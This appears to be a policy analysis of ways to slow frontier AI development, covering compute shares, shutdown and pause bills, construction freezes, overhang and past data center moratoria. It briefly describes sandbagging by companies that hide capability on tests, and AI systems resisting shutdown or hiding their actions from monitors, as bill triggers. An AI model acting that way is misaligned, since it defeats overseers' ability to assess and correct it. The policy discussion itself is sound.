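Most research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two. The proposal solves this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share of their compute, and auditors would mainly check that they had done so. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and then have to share the benefit with its rivals. Immediate publication slows the race in Gan's model for the same reason.

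To enforce the shares, outside or government auditors would work inside the companies with access similar to that of trusted employees. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. The government would also test the companies' unreleased models and adjust the shares based on how fast capabilities were improving.

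If the minimum share for outside customers were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, because any chips not serving customers would have to sit idle. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a pause with essentially no further preparation. It adds that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, might need approval from Congress.

The group identifies several ways in which companies could get around the shares, or in which the rules could go wrong:

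- A developer could have an outside company use its model to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The work would count as service to a customer. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.
- Before a pause began, companies could stockpile training data that their models had generated.
- Companies could train models to do badly on capability tests, so that the government saw no need for stricter shares. Auditors might catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research.
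- Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the safety research less useful.

A percentage is also a weak limit for a company with a lot of compute. Five percent of the 1-GW example site would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, enough to train a recent frontier model twice. That amount would grow as the company added sites. A limit on construction would help by restricting the company's total compute, while the percentage rule restricted how much of it went to capability research.

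Another drawback is that, according to the AI Futures Project, fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, although slowing down matters more once AI is speeding up its own development. An alternative would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a longer version of the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's principles. The nine-month wait would slow progress more at high levels of capability, but auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

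In the long run, the group would prefer a system that limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But nobody can check such an estimate the way an auditor checks a share of compute, so companies could lobby the assessors, and officials could use the system against a company they disliked.

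In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found commercial technology in use for fifteen. But the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari found none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state. The shares are therefore more realistic as a domestic rule checked by on-site auditors than as an agreement between rival governments.

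### Orders to shut down a model or stop training

A government could also give orders about particular models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) give such orders after an accident. The bill covers an AI system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If cloud computing becomes cheaper, companies will be able to use more compute before reaching the $100 million threshold, though DHS would review the definitions every year.

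Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. DHS could order them to take such steps if one of the following happened outside a structured test:

- The system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
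- The system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the fines would take more than five years to equal the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment, roughly $38 billion. The bill also allows a court order, so that might be the stronger deterrent.

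The U.S. House of Representatives bill would do little to slow training. DHS could act only after an incident, and the steps the bill lists apply to the system involved, so the developer could still train its next one. Even an accident as serious as the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

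The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) would limit AI training directly, by pausing work on "advanced" systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust that threshold each year.

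That threshold is about a tenth of the compute needed to train a recent frontier model. The 1-GW example site would reach it in about six hours, and a 20-MW site in about 12 days. The pause would therefore affect many developers well behind the frontier. Customers could keep using models already on the market, but the ban on modifying them could prevent developers from correcting dangerous behavior.

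Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that, after the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval for each release. Regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and AI that builds other AI. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

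Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover some existing models. The announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

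A training pause could begin as soon as the law took effect, whereas blocking new data centers would slow training only after the dates they would have opened. How long the pause lasted would depend heavily on the president. An administration that disliked it could end it sooner by quickly staffing the department and writing lenient rules, while one that favored it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

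Developers could also look for ways to make better models with less training. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model does much more computation for each answer, for instance by making many attempts. A model trained this way would fall below the threshold. The department could lower the threshold in response, but it would then have to supervise many more developers, including some whose models pose little danger.

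The table compares the main options, including the ordinary-day power cap that SB 6 does not provide.

| Limit | Who could impose it | Effect on training and inference | When it takes effect | How it could end or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction ban | Congress; states and local governments on their own land | Reduces future compute for both | Months to years, when unfinished sites would have opened | Repeal; construction elsewhere; a shift of existing chips to research |
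| Refusal of grid connections | Utilities and grid operators, under state and federal rules | Reduces future compute for both | Months to years; at once for a finished site awaiting power | On-site power; a move to another state |
| Emergency curtailment (SB 6) | ERCOT and Texas utilities | Interrupts both for a short time | Minutes to days | End of the emergency; backup generators |
| Ordinary-day power cap | Congress or a state, through a new law | Reduces total compute, but the developer chooses what to cut | Days | Repeal; more efficient chips; cuts to inference instead of training |
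| Minimum shares of compute | Federal government, perhaps with a new law | Limits capability research and protects inference for customers | Days for a simple pause; longer for audited shares | Disguised research; growth in total compute |
| Shutdown order (H.R. 9917) | DHS, after an incident | Stops inference on one system but not training of the next | Days after the incident | Appeal; exemption of unreleased models and tests |
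| Training pause (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Congress, then a new federal department | Stops training of advanced systems; released models keep running | As soon as the law takes effect | Lenient rules from the department; training below the threshold or abroad |

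## How much a limit would slow progress

A new limit slows AI only if it holds developers back more than the considerable shortages they already face. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into. Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said in February 2026 that he knew of no relief before 2028. *What If We Run Out of Capacity*, by the investor Tunguz, quotes both men and lists power, data centers, memory and ordinary processors as scarce.

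### Waiting for power, chips and buildings

Power equipment has some of the longest waits. Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage so that it can feed the grid, take nearly three years to arrive, according to Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack*. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have already sold the gas turbines they will make through 2029. These waits matter to builders because a data center's returns depend more on how soon it starts running than on energy costs or tax incentives, according to a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

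A freeze on construction partly overlaps with these waits. Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build, but its transformer takes 34 months to arrive. A one-year freeze would push completion of the building from month 24 to month 36, so the site would open in month 36 instead of month 34, a delay of two months. If the transformer were already in a warehouse, the same freeze would delay the opening by the full year.

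If chips are scarcer than data center space, then under a construction freeze in one place, the chips may just go to sites elsewhere. Total compute would hardly fall until the finished data centers were full.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer waits for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
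| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. Investors usually want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of compute even if nobody imposes a limit. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay that until about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be smaller. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

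The leading developers haven't slowed down much so far. OpenAI's data center power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The report projected another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Scarcity seems to have hurt developers with less money first, and a mild new limit would probably do the same.

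### Why a construction freeze acts late

Under a freeze on new permits, total compute may keep growing for a year or more as half-built sites open. Even after the last one opens, a frontier developer can still get more compute for research in other ways.

A company under a limit could get more compute for research most quickly by taking it from customers. A company that uses a third of its compute to serve customers can increase its research compute by at most half this way. If its compute has been quadrupling every year, that replaces only about three and a half months of growth.

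The leading AI companies could get much more compute by buying or renting it from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the total stopped growing and they took over all the rest, their compute would grow five- to sevenfold, which is 14 to 16 months of growth at the old rate. They could never get all of it, but they could get a good deal, and Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI. A freeze on the world's compute would therefore not immediately stop the leading companies' compute from growing.

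Newer chips also do more with the same power, so a site with a fixed power supply could still increase its compute unless upgrades were banned. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 900,000 two years later, a gain of roughly a third each year. At that rate, the site would need almost five years to quadruple its compute, while OpenAI has been quadrupling its own every year.

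### Better algorithms also need compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can still find better methods. How much this would help is uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

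Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given level of compute. The rise in capability matters more under a freeze, because a developer wants to know how far it can get with the chips it has.

A more serious complication is that many better methods help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gain it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), changes like these account for a factor of 2,700 in a 6,930-fold gain between 2012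 and 2023. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year, from methods that work equally well at any scale.

Algorithmic progress could exceed 9% a year under a freeze, because frontier developers already have a great deal of compute and could still benefit from new methods that work best at large scale. But growth in compute may have contributed more to past progress than the usual yearly figures suggest.

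Research on algorithms also needs compute. To test an idea, researchers train models with and without it, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. With a fixed number of chips, more researchers or better AI assistants would produce more ideas than the developer could test. Cunningham and colleagues call this a possible bottleneck. How much it would slow progress depends on how well good judgment can replace experiments.

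Suppose that ten times more experiment compute gives 2.5 times more research effort, as some forecasters have assumed based on interviews and surveys. Effort then rises with the 0.4 power of compute, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If experiment compute would otherwise have tripled every year, two years without growth leave it at a ninth of the level it would have reached. Research effort is then 9^0.4, or about 2.4, times lower. Because the shortfall builds up over the two years, effort during that time averages about two-thirds of what it would have been.

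Overall AI progress can be estimated by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. If compute would have grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the combined gain would have been 15-fold a year. During the freeze, compute adds nothing and algorithms improve at two-thirds of their usual pace, so the combined gain over two years is 9^(2/3), or about 4.3-fold. At the pace before the freeze, developers would have achieved that in six or seven months.

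The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly algorithmic progress before the freeze | Progress in 24 frozen months, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1 |
| 3-fold | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 9 |
| 60-fold | 11.5 |

Even at the highest estimate, AI would advance less in two years with frozen compute than in one ordinary year. But the calculation assumes that frontier developers' compute stops growing immediately, which a construction freeze would not achieve. It also assumes that AI's share of the research does not increase.

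### A forecast with slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how compute affects AI capabilities from past changes in the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that it can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

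Their model has two parts:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve faster with more experiment compute, but new ideas may get harder to find.

Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this implies that they grow in proportion:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

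If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

The model also predicts that, for a given set of algorithms, the time horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after they corrected for models whose size and training data were out of balance. The gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive.

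The forecast uses OpenAI's past research spending, reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and the company's own projections of future spending. Under those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterward. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

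Easier milestones are delayed less because developers reach them before the slowdown begins. A construction freeze would likewise do little to stop what AI developers were already about to build. The delays get longer if extra compute brings diminishing gains. In a version of the forecast that accounts for this, AI completes one-week tasks with 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The data end in 2025, so the link between compute and capability is more useful than the dates. That link is still uncertain because developers hired more researchers as they bought more chips, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They also estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but the confidence interval runs from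 about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The formula describes the long run, so applying it to a complete freeze requires some care. In the underlying model, researchers with constant compute keep finding improvements, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. Taken literally, the formula predicts no progress at all in this case.

### A freeze during an AI takeoff

Gan's model of racing companies allows a similar calculation for a period when AI is speeding up AI research. At full speed, the takeoff in the model lasts 18 months. A company that spends a different share of its compute on research finishes after T months, where

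e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T₀ is the original 18 months, x₀ is the original research share of 50%, and x is the new share. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Compute quadruples every year in the model, so research capacity doubles every year and γ is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058 a month. Halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff only from month 18 to month 22, because compute keeps growing.

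A freeze removes that growth. The company still has to do the same amount of research, but now at a constant capacity:

T = (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)/γ

If the research share stays the same, this is (2.83 − 1)/0.058, or about 32 months. That figure and the other changed durations in the table were calculated from Gan's formula and do not appear in his paper.

| Case | Takeoff period (months) |
|---|---|
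| Compute keeps quadrupling every year | 18 |
| Compute freezes at the start | 32 |
| Power freezes, but better chips add 40% to compute every year | 26 |
| Compute freezes, and all compute for customers moves to research | 23 |
| Compute grows for another 12 months, then freezes | 19 |

The last row is the closest to a freeze on new permits, because sites already under construction would keep opening for the first year. A freeze that began with the takeoff would lengthen it by only about a month. To slow the takeoff substantially, a government would have to start the freeze at least a year earlier or also stop work on unfinished sites.

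These durations depend on the 18-month starting point and on the assumption that AI becomes ten times as useful for research over the takeoff, with the same research compute. If AI needed many more chips to provide that help, a freeze would slow the takeoff by more than the table shows.

### Would software and agent tools make up for the lost compute?

Critics of a moratorium point out that developers can also improve the software around a model. Agent tools, for example, let a model edit files, run programs and check its own work. Developers can write better instructions and reference notes too. These are all text and fairly simple code, so they need no new data center and satellites can't see them.

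A construction freeze would not restrict this work, but many agent tools get better results by using more compute. If a model completes a task half the time and a program reliably recognizes a correct answer, two independent attempts succeed 75% of the time and three succeed 87.5% of the time, using two and three times the compute. If the model completes the task only 1% of the time, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. Under a freeze, the chips for those attempts would have to come from other customers or from research.

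Better instructions take less compute to use, though developers still need some to test different versions. It is hard to estimate how much such improvements would help a fixed model, because models and tools have improved together. Customers would probably keep getting more useful products for some time after a freeze, even as progress on the models slowed.

AI that does AI research could be a bigger problem for a freeze than agent tools. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could speed up with no growth in training compute or human labor. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, although it has been rising.

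If that estimate is right, AI is not yet good enough at research to make up for a freeze on compute. It may become good enough later, and a freeze that began after that would slow progress much less, unless a shortage of chips for experiments also limited the AI systems doing the research.

### What happens when a limit ends

Some limits leave developers with a large stock of unused compute, often called a compute overhang. If a government stops companies from training but lets them keep building data centers, they can resume training with far more compute than before once the limit ends. AI capabilities may then improve in a burst.

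*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) works out the effect of a one-year pause on a single developer. After the pause, the developer has four times as much compute as before, so it can follow its original path with an eighth of it instead of half. If it keeps using half, it makes up part of the delay.

A freeze on compute that lets research continue works differently. The table uses Gan's formulas and numbers to compare the two limits, each lasting 12 months from the start of the 18-month takeoff.

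| Limit | Time needed to finish after the limit ends (months) | Time the same work would have taken without a limit (months) | Total takeoff period (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops, but compute keeps growing | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| Compute stops growing, but research continues | 13 | 9 | 25 |

After the research pause, the developer completes the whole takeoff in 11 months instead of 18. After the compute freeze, it finishes the remaining work more slowly than it would have without a limit. The freeze delays the end of the takeoff by two months more than the pause does, even though research never stops. This assumes that the freeze takes effect immediately and that compute then grows at its old rate.

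Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. This is because the developer waits while its model is still fairly safe and later spends less time with more dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The result for early pauses assumes that training a stronger model is no more dangerous when development is faster. If haste causes mistakes that developers would otherwise catch, the burst of development after the pause could cancel the benefit.

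A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found such bursts uncommon in other technologies, with land speed records as a partial and short-lived example. AI may be different because a company can switch existing chips between tasks within days.

A construction freeze creates less of an overhang because developers would still have to build the delayed data centers, connect them to power and fill them with chips. They could prepare by getting permits, ordering electrical transformers and storing chips, and the new sites would contain better chips than originally planned. Researchers might also have a backlog of ideas waiting for a large training run. Growth could be faster than usual for a few years after the freeze, but it would not jump immediately.

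A cap on the electricity that finished sites use is riskier in this respect because the chips stay in place and the owner can switch them back on as soon as the cap ends. Rules that reserve most compute for customers have the same weakness, even though no chips sit idle.

A ceiling on compute may end without much warning. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways it could end: it expires, a court finds it illegal, or a government repeals it out of fear that an adversary is getting ahead. The paper also suggests raising the ceiling gradually, so that developers never get all the held-back compute at once.

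## What earlier limits on data centers and crypto mining did

Governments have halted data centers before, but to protect land and power supplies, not to slow AI. Some have also restricted cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI, uses specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Five cases since 2019 show how officials imposed such limits, how long they kept them, and how much construction or computing moved to places where the limits did not apply (displacement).

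### Singapore's pause and Malaysia's boom

Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 because they were using more and more electricity on an island with little land and few sources of clean power. Over five years the government had approved 768 MW of computing capacity on state industrial land, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to ministerial figures in Data Center Dynamics' *After the moratorium* (2022). Data centers consumed 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020. Solar panels on all available rooftops, reservoirs and coastal waters could supply only about 4% of demand by 2030.

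Singapore's data center pause was informal. Officials told the industry about it in 2019 but confirmed it publicly only at the end of 2020. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *EDB and IMDA launch pilot data centre call for application* later called it a "temporary pause". Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reported that companies could still complete some existing projects and expansions. Facebook, for example, had announced a 150-MW site in 2018 and still expected to open its first phase in 2022.

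In January 2022 Singapore's government replaced its pause on new data centers with a competition for small amounts of capacity. The first round offered up to 60 MW, in sites of 10 to 30 MW. Each site's total power use could be at most 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. The government received more than 20 proposals and provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four of them, according to the board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reported that a second round, for 200 MW, ran through March 2026.

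Singapore's data center capacity kept growing, but slowly for a booming industry. It was about 1,000 MW in 2021, and *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) reports more than 1,400 MW in February 2026.

Some of the projects that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Bridge Data Centres had planned to expand in Singapore, but the pause led it to speed up its Malaysian plans. It announced a 100-MW campus in Johor, with more capacity than Singapore awarded in its entire first round.

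The power drawn by data centers across Malaysia, including those in Johor, rose 83% in ten months, from 603 MW in June 2025 (EdgeProp, *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*) to 1,102 MW in April 2026 (EdgeProp, *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister*, 2026).

Singapore's pause can explain only part of this. Had Singapore kept approving about 150 MW a year for those three years, as it did before 2019, it would have added about 460 MW. Malaysia's consumption grew by more than that in the ten months to April 2026, four years after the pause ended. The pause brought developers to Johor, but much of the later growth probably came from worldwide demand for AI and Singapore's continuing shortage of land.

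Malaysia has also become more selective about data centers. In February 2026 it restricted new ones that were not linked to AI (Amin, 2026, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*). A neighbor that takes in displaced data centers can therefore run into the same shortages, although here AI projects kept their access.

### Grid connections around Dublin

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), halted most new data centers by restricting grid connections. In November 2021 it told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The criteria were so strict that they had the effect of a moratorium, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, although the CRU had rejected a moratorium as inappropriate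 and contrary to government policy. The direction applied to new offers, so sites that already had a connection could keep running.

The direction lasted four years. In December 2025 the CRU replaced it with conditions, which DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out for sites that can draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 10 MW. The CRU looks at a site's location and at whether its owner can provide two things:

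- new generation on site or close by that operators can turn on when they need it; batteries also count, and The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported that the capacity must match the site's own demand
- new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's annual demand

Under these conditions, the owner of a data center that draws 100 MW all year would need 100 MW of power plants or batteries, plus renewables that average 80 MW. Supplying that 80 MW from wind would take about 270 MW of turbines if they average 30% of their maximum output over a year. A company buying AI chips could afford this more easily than a small hosting firm, so the conditions may slow the richest AI developers least.

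Ireland is more useful as an example of how to design a limit than as a measure of how much a limit pushes projects elsewhere. A project that could not get power in Dublin might have gone to any of several European cities, where it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

### The halt around Amsterdam

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped allowing new data centers, with almost no warning. Data centers used about 18% of Haarlemmermeer's electricity, and parts of the grid had run out of capacity, according to the Municipality of Haarlemmermeer (2020). The data centers also competed with other businesses for land.

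The municipalities had few other ways to refuse a project. Many data centers fitted the existing zoning plans, and grid companies were legally required to supply them, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The councils therefore passed a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, or preparatory decision, which freezes the situation while a council writes a new zoning plan. In Haarlemmermeer it took effect the next day, covered the whole municipality and lasted one year, according to the municipality's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). The Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019) told members that the decision did not affect projects already under way.

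When the halt ended in 2020, the new plans allowed a lot of growth. Haarlemmermeer set aside 750 MVA until 2030 on four campuses, and Amsterdam set aside 670 MVA in four districts, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. Together, the two allocations exceed the power used by the 1-GW example site, but they are spread over eight places.

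Amsterdam later tightened its rules again. According to the municipality's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023), the council passed a second preparatory decision in November 2023 while it gave legal force to a "no, unless" policy, under which data centers are unwelcome by default.

Amsterdam kept its data center industry after the halt and was still Europe's third-largest market almost five years later. A source in Data Center Dynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* expected Paris to overtake it soon, but it is unclear how much the halt contributed to this, since Paris was growing anyway.

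### China's ban on crypto mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers to solve a numerical puzzle, and the first to solve it receives new coins. In June 2021 China banned mining and told banks to stop handling Bitcoin transactions, mainly to limit financial risk and energy use. The ban allowed no exemptions and had no end date.

China hosted more than three-quarters of the world's crypto mining in September 2019, according to Cambridge University estimates that Citi Newsroom reported. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that China's share was already falling sharply before the ban, so the ban cannot account for the whole decline.

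World mining fell 38% at first, then rebounded 20% in July and August as owners shipped machines abroad and restarted them. If each percentage is relative to the level just before that change, mining was still about a quarter below its old level at the end of August. By April 2022 it had reached a new record, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The United States then hosted 38% of world mining and Kazakhstan 13%.

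China's share was back at 21%. Its reported share had dropped to zero in July 2021, but that figure was probably wrong. The Cambridge researchers work out locations from data that groups of miners, called pools, give them. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) reported that miners in China seem to have routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe. The 21% has the same weakness, because some miners may still have been hiding their locations. The world total is more reliable, since researchers can estimate it from the network's output without knowing where the miners are.

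Bitcoin replaces lost computing power unusually quickly. The network issues coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them. After 38% of the computing power went offline, each remaining machine could expect about 60% more coins, which gave miners elsewhere a strong reason to expand. Mining machines are also small enough to ship easily and can run in a warehouse. A frontier AI site is much harder to move or hide because it needs liquid cooling and hundreds of megawatts of power.

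### New York's pause on some crypto mining

Some crypto miners in New York had bought old fossil-fuel power plants and used the electricity on site. In November 2022, the state stopped issuing permits for such operations for two years because of their greenhouse gas emissions. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), the law covered only mining that used carbon-based power generated "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Miners could still use the grid or renewable power.

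The two best-known fossil-fuel miners, Greenidge and Digihost, kept operating because the moratorium was not retroactive. Few new miners would have come anyway while Bitcoin prices were so low, according to *New York’s cryptomining law spotlights industry’s massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022). A later decision upholding the state's refusal to renew Greenidge's air permit did cite the moratorium in support, according to *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit* by Earthjustice, which campaigned against the plant.

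State officials were supposed to finish an environmental study by November 2023 so that legislators could decide what to do next. Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the study was still unfinished a month before the moratorium expired in November 2024. A draft followed in 2025. According to *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*, an anonymous Blockchaining article, the draft estimated that eleven operators in the state used 7.7 terawatt-hours a year and generated 1.6 of them on site. If that is right, mining powered by on-site generation, the kind the moratorium covered, accounted for only about a fifth of the electricity these operators used.

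### Why these governments could act

| Case | Legal form | What could continue | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Informal pause on approvals | Some projects and expansions already under way | 2019 to January 2022 | Competition for limited capacity |
| Ireland | Regulator's direction to grid operators | Sites with a connection | November 2021 to December 2025 | Duty to add generation or batteries, and renewables |
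| Amsterdam area | Preparatory decision under planning law | Projects already under way | One year from July 2019 | Growth in set zones; stricter rules in Amsterdam from 2023 |
| China | National ban | Nothing, legally | No end date | Hidden mining |
| New York | Law against new air permits | Existing plants; grid and renewable power | November 2022 to November 2024 | Expiry with the study unfinished |

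Outside China, officials used existing powers or added a narrow rule to them. They could cite a crowded grid, scarce land or local emissions without having to prove that the computing itself was dangerous. They also spared most existing businesses, so fewer companies had a reason to fight the limits.

Singapore, Ireland and the Dutch municipalities all turned their limits on data centers into conditions for approval. They wanted the jobs and investment, but on better terms, and the pause gave them time to write those terms. A government worried about AI might be tempted to do the same. A company that could pay for batteries and wind farms would then be free to build, and its training would be delayed only by the time it took to meet the conditions.

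In most of these cases, displacement did not defeat the purpose of the limit. Singapore wanted to limit its own emissions and power demand, and a data center in Johor added to neither. When the government chose the winners of its first round, it even valued their links to offshore data centers. The five cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a limit would work if its designers tried to prevent displacement, for example with export controls or similar rules in neighboring countries.

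Earlier limits on data centers and crypto mining are evidence that a limit in one place doesn't hold back the world for long. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the strongest example, because it removed a large share of world capacity at once and the total still recovered in less than a year. AI data centers would take longer to replace, but the companies that would replace them have far more money than Bitcoin miners did.

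### Where American projects are going

The United States is now the main place to watch for displacement. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, counts nine states whose current or incoming governor has either paused new data centers or pledged to do so. Developers plan to build 158.6 GW in these nine states, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. The 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less likely to be paused because the pledges mostly concern new projects.

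Planned capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build. Cleanview's figures imply a national total of about 390 GW, while another tracker, Modo Energy, lists 633 GW. Only about 6 GW came online in 2025, a record year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Developers often propose more sites than they need, so a dropped project may not have moved elsewhere.

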